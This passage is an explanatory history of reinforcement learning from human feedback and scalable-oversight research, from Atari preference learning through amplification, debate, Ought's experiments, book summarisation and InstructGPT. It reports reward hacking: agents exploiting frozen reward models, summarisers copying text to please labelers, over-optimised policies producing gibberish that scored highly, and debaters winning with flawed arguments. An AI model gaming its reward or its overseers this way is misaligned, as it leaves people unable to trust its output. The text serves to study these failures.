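The researchers tried the simpler method of collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played the same rally over and over. The reward model had been trained only on clips of the agent's early play, so its predictions were poor when the agent improved and reached situations that nobody had judged.

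Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze reward models from successful training runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. When fresh comparisons arrived throughout training, people could mark down each trick soon after it appeared, and the researchers found no lasting exploits of this kind.

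That works as long as a person can recognise the trick. People usually can in Atari games, but the evaluators of the robot hand could not.

In the 2018 experiments, the researchers estimated that a person giving preferences supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Training the agent first on recordings of an expert player typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, preferences alone produced no progress, because raters couldn't reward good exploration that the agent never tried.

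### From games to language

Games were convenient for testing the method, but the amplification plan needed language, because a person can't ask an assistant a question or follow up on its answer through clips of a robot. Christiano intended to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. He later judged both schedules too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

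In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who went on to lead the work on OpenAI's GPT models, helped Christiano build a prototype using an older type of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He also wanted to start with RLHF, then go beyond it using debate, and was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to do it. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

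The team published its results as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a novel in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit.

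The reward model was trained much as it had been in 2017, except that labelers picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two. Reading the passage takes time, and showing more options yields more information from each reading. The formula for the probability of a labeler's choice has four terms in the denominator instead of two.

### A penalty for drifting

Language required one important addition. A reward model that has learned to recognise cheerful prose can be very wrong about strings of words that no person would write. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from its score:

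R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here x is the passage or article, y is the text the model writes in response, and r is the reward model's score. The fraction is the probability that the policy being trained, π, writes y, divided by the probability that the original language model, ρ, writes it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over everything the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call this a KL penalty.

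For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1. They had scaled the scores so that the original model's outputs had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If training makes a summary a thousand times as likely as it was under the original model, the penalty is 0.1 × log(1,000), or about 0.69, so the summary has to score about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher to offset it.

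The effect of β is easier to see in the best possible policy under this reward. It writes each text with a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Training multiplies the original model's probability for each text by a factor that increases with the text's reward. One extra point of reward makes a text about 7 times as likely relative to the alternatives if β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.1, so a small β makes the result depend heavily on the reward model.

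The penalty encourages the policy to keep some variety in its writing and keeps it close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score. In the style tasks, labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and the penalty was supposed to keep it coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, a model trained to get a high score from a program that detects positive reviews produced phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

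A coding mistake showed that the penalty can keep a model's text fluent but can't keep its content acceptable. The mistake reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent text that was always sexually explicit, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

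### The smart copiers

For style, training on 5,000 comparisons was enough. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and training on 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference.

Training the model to summarise took 60,000 comparisons, and the results looked even better. On the Reddit posts, labelers preferred the summary from a modest 2019 language model to the one written by the post's own author 96% of the time. (Reddit users label these summaries "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", and researchers call the dataset by the same name.) Ziegler and colleagues called the result worrisome and examined the model's summaries.

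The summarization model copied most of its sentences straight from the original text, 71% of them for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The researchers described their models as "smart copiers" because the models skipped greetings and other preamble before choosing what to copy. But labelers slightly preferred summaries that were just the first three sentences of the original.

| How often labelers preferred the trained model to | Reddit posts | News articles |
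|---|---|---|
| the original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| the human summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Copying does help accuracy, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. For the model that copied, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained to imitate human summaries. The imitation model paraphrased more, but it often swapped names or merged sentences into something false.

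The researchers told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instruction against copying, so copying was a reasonable way to score well. The instructions don't explain why labelers rejected nearly all the human summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether the words appeared in the original, which is a quick way to confirm accuracy. Labelers were working quickly on a stream of new outputs, which made the habit hard to notice and correct. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler agreed only around 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

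RLHF had worked as designed here, in the sense that the model learned what labelers rewarded, but the researchers had wanted something else. They also called it "perilous" to test a model with the same labelers who trained it, because a high score can simply mean that the model has learned their quirks.

Anyone can read a Reddit post and judge a short summary of it, so this wasn't the problem amplification was designed to solve. The labelers could have judged the summaries properly, but the conditions of the job gave them little reason to. On a task like the footbridge report, where a proper check takes a month, the temptation to check something easier would be much stronger.

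Ziegler and colleagues still presented the work as part of the larger plan. In their conclusion, they named amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as methods that need people and models to communicate, and called training on human preferences in language "a step in the direction of scalable reward learning for language". They did not think language models were ready for the full versions of those methods.

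### Better labels

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), fixed the copying problem largely through better management.

The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches, retrained on everything collected so far, and repeated, so labelers no longer had to keep up with a model that was changing as they worked. They hired labelers by the hour, trained them on examples with explanations, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest ones. Labelers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it.

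On a set of summary comparisons that both groups had judged, labelers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Each comparison had only two options, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and these figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019.

The models were also larger, in the style of GPT-3, and learned to imitate Reddit summaries before receiving any human feedback. The model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on feedback beat the human summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. A feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 65% of the time, even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. It copied no more than its imitation-trained counterpart. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all its feedback had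 been about Reddit posts.

The reward model had learned more than surface features. When the researchers took a summary and swapped who did what to whom, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. However, it was biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only about 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

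This work cost more than the $36 of labour in 2017. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one specialised processor for 320 days. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to also pay people for as many hours to write excellent summaries for a model to imitate. Their experiments therefore show that human feedback beats imitating ordinary Reddit users, but not whether it beats imitating careful writers hired at the same cost.

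### Pushing the reward model too hard

The researchers also tested how far they could trust the reward model. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more, the reward model kept predicting better summaries while labelers liked them less, and eventually a higher score meant a worse summary. The final models in the paper had moved 14 and 18 units of KL divergence from where they started. At around 250 units, the summary of a complaint about a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by swearing and a plea for help. Other posts, about a roommate's rent or an unfulfilled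 wish to take up gymnastics, were summarised in much the same words.

Readers can still tell what the posts were about, and they can see without an assistant's help that something has gone wrong with the fridge summary. The researchers could compare the reward model's judgments with people's at every stage and choose a penalty that stopped training in time. This method depends on having judges who can still tell good outputs from bad ones after the reward model has become unreliable.

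Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training models to help with the evaluation, citing the 2018 paper on amplification. By then Christiano thought RLHF was ready for use in products. Some of the team began applying it to products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which became a separate team. Others started on simple tasks where people needed a model's help with parts of the work, beginning with summarizing whole books. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 experiments from DeepMind, took over the original team.

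## 2018 to 2021: attempts at amplification itself

While colleagues at OpenAI were getting RLHF to work on language, Christiano tested amplification separately, on puzzles that needed neither language nor people. RLHF covered the half of his plan in which a model learns from an overseer. In the other half, a model and an overseer built from copies of it would have to keep improving each other without any outside measure of success, and their errors might compound instead.

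### Four processes at once

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues ran four processes at the same time. X is the model, and H is the expert that splits up questions. In the plan H is a person, but the experiments used a short program instead.

1. The system picks a question. H breaks it into subquestions, X answers them, and H combines the answers. The system records every decision H makes.
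2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with X answering the subquestions, works through many more questions.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without any subquestions.

Like the reward model in RLHF, H′ saves the overseer's time, but it predicts how a person would break a question into smaller ones. H′ must keep learning throughout training because H's decisions depend on X's answers, which keep changing. Reward models in the Atari experiments needed new comparisons for much the same reason.

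### Forty-five moves

One of the five puzzles is about repeating a permutation, which is a rearrangement of a set of items. For example, 64 numbered chairs might each hold a card with the number of a chair to move to, with no two cards the same. The task is to work out where someone ends up if they start in chair 5 and follow the cards for 45 moves.

If σ(x) is the number on the card at chair x, the question asks for σ^45(5). H knows how to read a card and how to halve the number of moves:

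σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Since 45 is 22 + 22 + 1, H asks X where someone who starts in chair 5 will be after 22 moves. Suppose X answers 17. H then asks where someone who starts in chair 17 will be after 22 moves, and X answers 60. Of the 64 cards, H reads only the one at chair 60. It has the number 9 on it, so H gives 9 as the final answer.

At the start of training, X can't help, but H can handle two or three moves just by reading cards. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can use X to answer questions about four to seven moves. The limit then rises to 15, 31 and finally 63 moves, which covers the whole puzzle. Once trained, X answers in one step and sees all the cards at once, so it may use a method quite different from halving.

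Some accuracy is lost as the number of moves grows. The 45-move answer is only reliable if both 22-move answers are right. If X gets 98% of the 22-move questions right and its mistakes are independent, H and X together get about 96% of the 45-move questions right, and X then learns from those slightly worse answers. Christiano and colleagues observed this pattern, but the losses were small enough for X to keep catching up.

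Another puzzle, finding the shortest route through a network, is harder to split. Suppose X has to find the route from a station to a museum. H can't cut the route in half without knowing where the middle is. To find the first junction on the route, H compares a guess from X with an alternative, which is either a second answer from X or a random neighbouring junction. H asks X how far each one is from the museum and keeps the closer one. X's guesses improve because H repeatedly chooses between them, even though X also supplies the distances.

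X learned to solve all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification called on H only 7,000 times for the permutation puzzle and 24,000 times for the shortest-routes puzzle, the most demanding of the five. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, which matters little if H is a person and computation is plentiful.

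These figures are encouraging evidence that the loop is stable, but they probably understate what it would require on realistic tasks. The rule for halving fits on one line, so H′ could learn it from a few thousand examples. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more, and H′ might have to be a good language model to learn how a bridge engineer splits up a safety review. It was also still unclear whether people could split such tasks at all.

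Another limitation was the choice of training questions, because X has to practise on every kind of subquestion that H might ask. In the permutation puzzle this happens automatically, because a question about 22 moves is the same kind as one about 45. Someone who wants X to judge whether a footbridge is safe would also have to train it on questions about soil samples, steel grades and construction schedules, in sensible proportions. Christiano and colleagues left the choice of questions to whoever designs the system.

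### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Amplification relies on the person to ask the right questions. In May 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which a model does much of that work. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers in short turns, a person judges which copy won, and training rewards that copy.

In the bridge example, one copy argues that the design is safe. The other replies that the joint at the north end is too weak. The first cites the joint's strength, given on page 61, and the second points out that the load given on page 63 is higher. The judge has to compare the two numbers but doesn't have to think of checking the joint, which a person splitting up the question could easily fail to do.

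Debate also requires the judge to look at much less. Suppose the full case for an answer rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for five levels, with 100,000 claims at the bottom. If the debaters disagree about the answer, they can find one claim they disagree about at each level, and the judge follows only that path.

Irving and his co-authors made a similar argument using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check, by checking the evidence from a single AI. In theory, the same judge watching two perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a much larger class. The result depends on perfect play, and later work found that a debater can sometimes win with a long argument whose flaw its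 opponent can't locate.

"AI safety via debate" reported a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, it was right 88.9% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about their values, a protection that a judge of written arguments doesn't have.

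One disadvantage of debate is that a debater answers subquestions while defending a particular answer to the main question, so it has a stake in what those answers are. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, and training rewards it only for that answer. Christiano and colleagues considered this the largest conceptual difference between the two methods.

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in November 2018. It splits up the work of judging a task's result but not the task itself. For example, one model designs an entire footbridge, and another names the greatest weakness in the design. A person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then rates the design accordingly. Researchers first train the second model with ordinary human feedback, which is possible if judging a criticism is easier than judging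 a design. If judging the criticism is still too hard, they train a third model to help.

This can look a lot like debate when the person only passes or fails the design, because the designer succeeds if the weakness turns out not to matter and the critic succeeds if it does. But a helper in recursive reward modelling doesn't have to be an opponent. It might summarise the calculations or run a simulation, and training would reward it for being useful to the person.

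Debate and recursive reward modelling both build directly on RLHF. Debaters need far more practice than a person could watch, so a reward model has to learn to predict the judge's verdicts. Recursive reward modelling is RLHF repeated with better-equipped judges. The 2018 version of amplification, by contrast, used no reward model. Christiano later described debate and recursive reward modelling as plausible ways to align systems somewhat more capable than people, and as a reason getting RLHF to work had been worthwhile.

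### People in place of models

In 2018, no language model could break an engineering question into parts or sustain an argument about one, so Ought, a non-profit research group with Christiano on its board, used people in place of models. It wanted to know when a group can do complex thinking if each member sees only a small piece of the problem. Ought called this way of dividing up the thinking "factored cognition".

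An amplified overseer is supposed to resemble a very large team of people who each work on a small part of a problem. If real people can't solve problems this way, training models to imitate them is unlikely to help. Experiments with people could also start without waiting for better models.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* project produced several tools for breaking questions into smaller ones, including a command-line program named Patchwork and a web app named Mosaic. A Mosaic user could pass on a question with pointers to other material, so the next person could open only what they needed. In another experiment, people worked together on programming puzzles using an app named Relay. Ought (2018) explained that it dropped the strict question-and-answer structure in Relay to see what ways of dividing the work people would invent.

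Managing the process was part of the difficulty. A system with hundreds of workers and thousands of open questions has to decide which worker sees which question next. Ought wanted the system to answer that question like any other, and expected the system's reasoning about its own work to be critical to the success of factored cognition.

Failures were hard to learn from. In a separate experiment, groups tackled maths problems in a similar way and struggled, but the organisers couldn't tell why, so the result gave little guidance about what to try next. One commentator noted that Ought tended to choose experiments whose success would support a case for safety, such as solving the hardest exercises in a textbook. Failure at something that difficult, with a small group and no automation, would not show that factored cognition was impossible.

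### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought's most informative experiment was a less ambitious one, which tested whether people could judge an argument about a text they had not read when each person saw only one step of the argument (Ought, 2020).

The texts were film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then made a case for the claim with a few subclaims, each supported by quotations. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the case.

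Some judges saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step passed. In the debate proposal, by comparison, judges normally see the whole exchange.

Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the best result that met Ought's standard for avoiding false claims was:

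| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |

The method judged 69% of the 49 claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, since 25 were false. The method was good at rejecting false claims but also rejected most of the true ones. Ought cared more about rejecting false claims than accepting true ones, because an overseer that approves bad work is more dangerous than one that rejects good work.

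However, the researchers chose the threshold for accepting a step after seeing the data. The rule behind the table rejected a step if roughly the most sceptical judge thought the claim less than 23% likely. Under a more ordinary rule, which ignored the most sceptical quarter of judges and required a probability above 50%, the method wrongly accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the choice of rule made a large difference, and Ought described the method as brittle.

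Ought had hoped deeper arguments would be easier to judge because they break the reasoning into smaller steps. One-level arguments reached 65% accuracy, but Ought couldn't tell from the data whether the difference from 69% was real.

Some mistakes came from the loss of context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had a college degree, but the evidence of their age was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation.

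Judges made other mistakes by overlooking missing evidence. In one argument, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about it spreading, but not that the reviewer was excited because of its politics. The reviewer was in fact praising the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, which can't show that evidence is missing.

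Judges accepted nine false claims under the more ordinary rule, and missing evidence contributed to eight of them. Ought suggested letting experts explain their rebuttals, which might have solved much of the problem. An expert who could say "nothing here shows that the reviewer liked the politics" would have made the judge's task far easier. The experiment is therefore better evidence against its own rules for rebuttal than against splitting up arguments in general.

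Under the weakest-link rule, sound arguments are more likely to be rejected by mistake as they get deeper, and better rebuttals wouldn't solve this. If every claim rests on three subclaims, a two-level argument has four steps to judge and a five-level argument has 121. Suppose judges accept each valid step 99% of the time, independently. A sound argument then passes 96% of the time at two levels but only about 30% of the time at five. Ought hoped to reach five levels eventually, and to judge claims about whole collections of books. Judges would have to become much more reliable as the steps became smaller, or the system would need some way to recover from a mistaken judgement.

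Language models had the same difficulty. EleutherAI, a research collective, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic problems broken into steps and found that it made more mistakes as the nesting became deeper. The final answer is right only if every step is right. GPT-3 also began to make mistakes with the brackets, which have little to do with arithmetic but also make the final answer wrong.

Ought later largely ended its series of controlled experiments on people and turned to Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to help with work such as finding and reviewing scientific papers. Ought was still interested in splitting up reasoning, and argued that people should be able to inspect an AI's steps as well as its results. But Elicit had to be useful to its customers whether or not it helped answer the question about amplification.

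### A book that the labelers had not read

Meanwhile, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. This was a real task, and the books were too long for a labeler to judge the summaries quickly.

A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated the process until one summary remained. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, and usually needed two more levels to produce the final summary. The researchers also gave the model earlier summaries from the same level to help it follow the story.

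The program always cut books up in the same way, so nobody had to decide how to split the task. This was simpler than amplification, in which a person chooses the subquestions, but the project was still the first serious attempt to apply the idea to a difficult task involving ordinary language.

The team trained the model with RLHF, much as it had done with Reddit posts. Labelers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries. At the lowest level, they read a passage from the book. At higher levels, they read only the summaries from the level below, so they could judge a summary of several chapters without reading the chapters. The model's summaries were therefore helping people supervise the model on a larger task, as amplification requires.

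Wu and colleagues estimated that each judgement or example would have cost over 50 times as much to collect without the tree, because a labeler would have had to read an entire book each time.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its models on the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to the reading site Goodreads, none of which the models could have seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. Many of the model's summaries contained the important events but read like a list.

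One of the model's better summaries was of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. It covered the healthcare law, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. It ended with Obama wondering whether other parts of government could work together as well as the people behind the raid had. It left out nearly everything before his presidency, including his childhood and marriage, which the best human summary described at length.

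### What got lost between the levels

The summary of a whole book scored lower than the summaries at any lower level. A mistake at the lowest level can reach the final summary, and each level adds its own mistakes. Training also changed the inputs to higher levels, because as the model got better at summarising passages, its summaries differed from the older version's output that it had learned to work with.

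In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance. The model's input contained only the passage and some earlier summaries, and its summary described a marriage proposal.

A labeler at the next level would have had no reason to object. Wu and colleagues asked labelers to compare each summary only with the text the model had been given, which here would have mentioned a proposal. A higher-level summary that repeated the mistake would have matched its source, and one that correctly described a dance would have looked invented. The lower-level summaries saved labelers from reading the book, but they also left out the evidence labelers needed to catch the mistake.

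Checking more carefully against the original could have caught this error, and the tree made it fairly easy to trace an isolated fact to its source. Other problems were harder to fix. In a mystery novel, a detail from chapter two may become important only in chapter thirty, after the summary of chapter two has dropped it. Love or resentment may build up through many moments that are each too minor to include in a summary. Wu and colleagues thought a model might do better if it chose how to split a book, but that even this might not be enough.

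Feedback from the upper levels mattered surprisingly little. Models trained only on the first subtree, meaning the opening 10 to 13 passages and the one summary that combined them, summarised whole books about as well as models trained at every level. The final 175-billion-parameter model trained on full trees was noticeably worse than the one before it, so most of the paper's results come from the earlier version.

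Feedback on an easy part of the task carried over to the rest, which is convenient for summarising books but less encouraging for amplification. Most of the hard-to-judge work was in the upper levels, so feedback from assisted labelers should have been most valuable there, but the experiment showed no benefit from adding it. The team had chosen which parts to train on ad hoc, so a better training schedule might have produced a different result.

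Wu and colleagues also left out distillation, the last step of the cycle, in which a single model learns to go straight from a book to its summary. Their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words, and building one that could read a whole novel would have been a separate project. Distillation would also have saved little computation, since most of it went into reading the passages. Without this step, the finished system still had to produce more than 200 separate summaries for a typical book. Improved models did supply the lower-level summaries in later rounds of training, so part of the cycle was in place. But no model learned to do the whole task directly and then helped people with a harder one.

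RLHF was the clearest success. The team's earlier work on Reddit posts had left open whether human feedback was better than imitating careful writers. This time, the same trained labelers both wrote summaries and compared them. On single passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. A comparison also took a third as long as writing a summary. These results gave anyone with a limited labeling budget a strong reason to use RLHF, whether or not they split the task into a tree of subtasks.

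### Christiano's return to theory

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, before the team published the book results, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit for theoretical research. He has said little about the decision beyond wanting to return to theory. His comments in 2023 suggest why he thought theory was needed. He considered it unlikely that either amplification or debate would keep working indefinitely as models became more capable, unless someone made a major conceptual advance, and he was working on one. He also thought that experiments on splitting up tasks made more sense inside the large AI companies, because such experiments benefit so much from large models.

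Christiano attributed the disappointing results so far mainly to the weakness of the models, not to the deeper theoretical problems. He thought research on debate and decomposition had mostly been dealing with "more boring practical issues". In early 2023, replying to a critic of his work on RLHF, he wrote that he had expected these methods to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, and had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

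OpenAI later listed Curie, the second largest of the four GPT-3 models it offered to customers, as having 6.7 billion parameters. If Christiano was counting parameters, a hundredfold error means the methods needed a model with closer to 700 billion, four times the size of the largest model in the book experiments. He called working on decomposition with GPT-3 premature and said it was his main regret about that research. Leike gave a similar explanation for the lack of published progress on debate and related methods. He said few people wanted to run more toy experiments or experiments with only human participants, and language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

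Weak models plausibly explain much of what went wrong with the books. A model that could read the whole chapter would probably have recognised an invitation to dance. But weak models can't explain the results of Ought's film experiment, because people did all the work. Larger models would have helped there only if they were better than people at noticing missing evidence, or if the rules had let someone point it out.

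## 2020 to 2023: human feedback becomes a product technique

While some of OpenAI's alignment researchers were teaching GPT-3 to summarise novels, Ryan Lowe's group was adapting it for paying customers. The group applied the human feedback method that had worked for summarising Reddit posts to whatever people asked the model to do. Jan Leike's team kept working on how to supervise tasks that people can't judge, and OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan still included both lines of work.

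The separation was gradual. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, the main result of the product work, as a joint project of the alignment team, led by Lowe and Leike. Christiano was a co-author, although he had left OpenAI more than a year before the paper came out in March 2022.

### Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let programmers send text to the model and get text back. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When OpenAI researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback, started telling the story.

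The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, the requests that people type into a model. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The model from the first step practised on 31,000 customer prompts while the reward model scored its answers. This step needed no new human labels.

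OpenAI's contractors had to write the earliest prompts because GPT-3's customers rarely sent it plain instructions. In January 2021 OpenAI released an early version of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations, and people who tried it supplied many of the later prompts.

Ranking several answers at once yields more comparisons from each reading. Ranking four answers produces six pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so 33,000 prompts yield between 198,000 and about 1.2 million pairs. But the pairs overlap, since each of nine answers appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the training examples too closely to predict new ones well. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

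During the last step, the policy learned to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + γ log π(z).

The reward and the KL penalty are the same as in 2019, except that ρ is now the model trained on demonstrations. In the new term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. This term trains the policy to keep predicting ordinary writing, and γ sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this drop in performance an "alignment tax", and worried that companies would avoid methods with a high tax. The new term removed most of the drop, which a stronger KL penalty had failed to do.

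### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 did worse partly because it needed careful prompting, so the researchers also tested it with a preamble before each request. Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for the best preamble, and Almeida's was chosen. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this preamble 71% of the time. They also preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time.

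Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This mattered commercially because smaller models cost less to run, and training with human feedback on a few tens of thousands of prompts had improved responses more, in the labelers' judgment, than making the model a hundred times larger.

On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT also made things up less often, 21% of the time compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful but more toxic when asked to be offensive, because it followed instructions better. The researchers found no improvement in bias.

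Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the labelers' instructions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility, and suspected that the reward model had learned to do the same.

Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did, which rules out the worry that the model had only learned the quirks of 40 people. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim to have captured human values. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they were following OpenAI's instructions. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that started with its own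 employees.

### Less than 2% of the computing

GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second completes in a day.) Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. Together, these two steps used about 1.8% as much computing as the original training. This comparison doesn't include the labelers' pay.

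In 2017, Christiano thought a 20% overhead would be acceptable for a safe system. InstructGPT's overhead was less than 2%. But half of Christiano's 20% was for running an amplified overseer, whereas InstructGPT used contractors to rank answers.

Ouyang and colleagues drew several lessons for alignment research, including that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment for their customers' tasks than training larger ones. Another was that the model followed instructions in settings where it had received little feedback, such as questions about computer code. This matters because nobody can supervise a model on everything it does. They also welcomed the chance to test alignment methods on real customers, after years of work on theory and on "small synthetic domains", which they said included the 2018 amplification puzzles.

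"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) still described RLHF as an important building block for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. But it acknowledged that improving current models meant not directly facing problems that arise only with superhuman ones. None of its experiments used a model to help labelers judge answers.

### The InstructGPT that customers used

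InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the company's first use of its alignment research in a product. A footnote said that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" training method.

Few people noticed the footnote. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* recounts months of conversations with dozens of people that attributed the odd habits of one of these models, text-davinci-002, to RLHF. Nobody had objected. In fact, OpenAI hadn't used reinforcement learning on it. The company had trained it to imitate answers written by people and answers from earlier models that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. Human judgement still determined what the model learned, but OpenAI hadn't trained a policy against a reward model.

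API customers did not get a model trained with the InstructGPT paper's method until November 28, 2022, when OpenAI released text-davinci-003. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), Leike said the model scored higher with human raters "without being fundamentally more capable". ChatGPT came out two days later.

### ChatGPT

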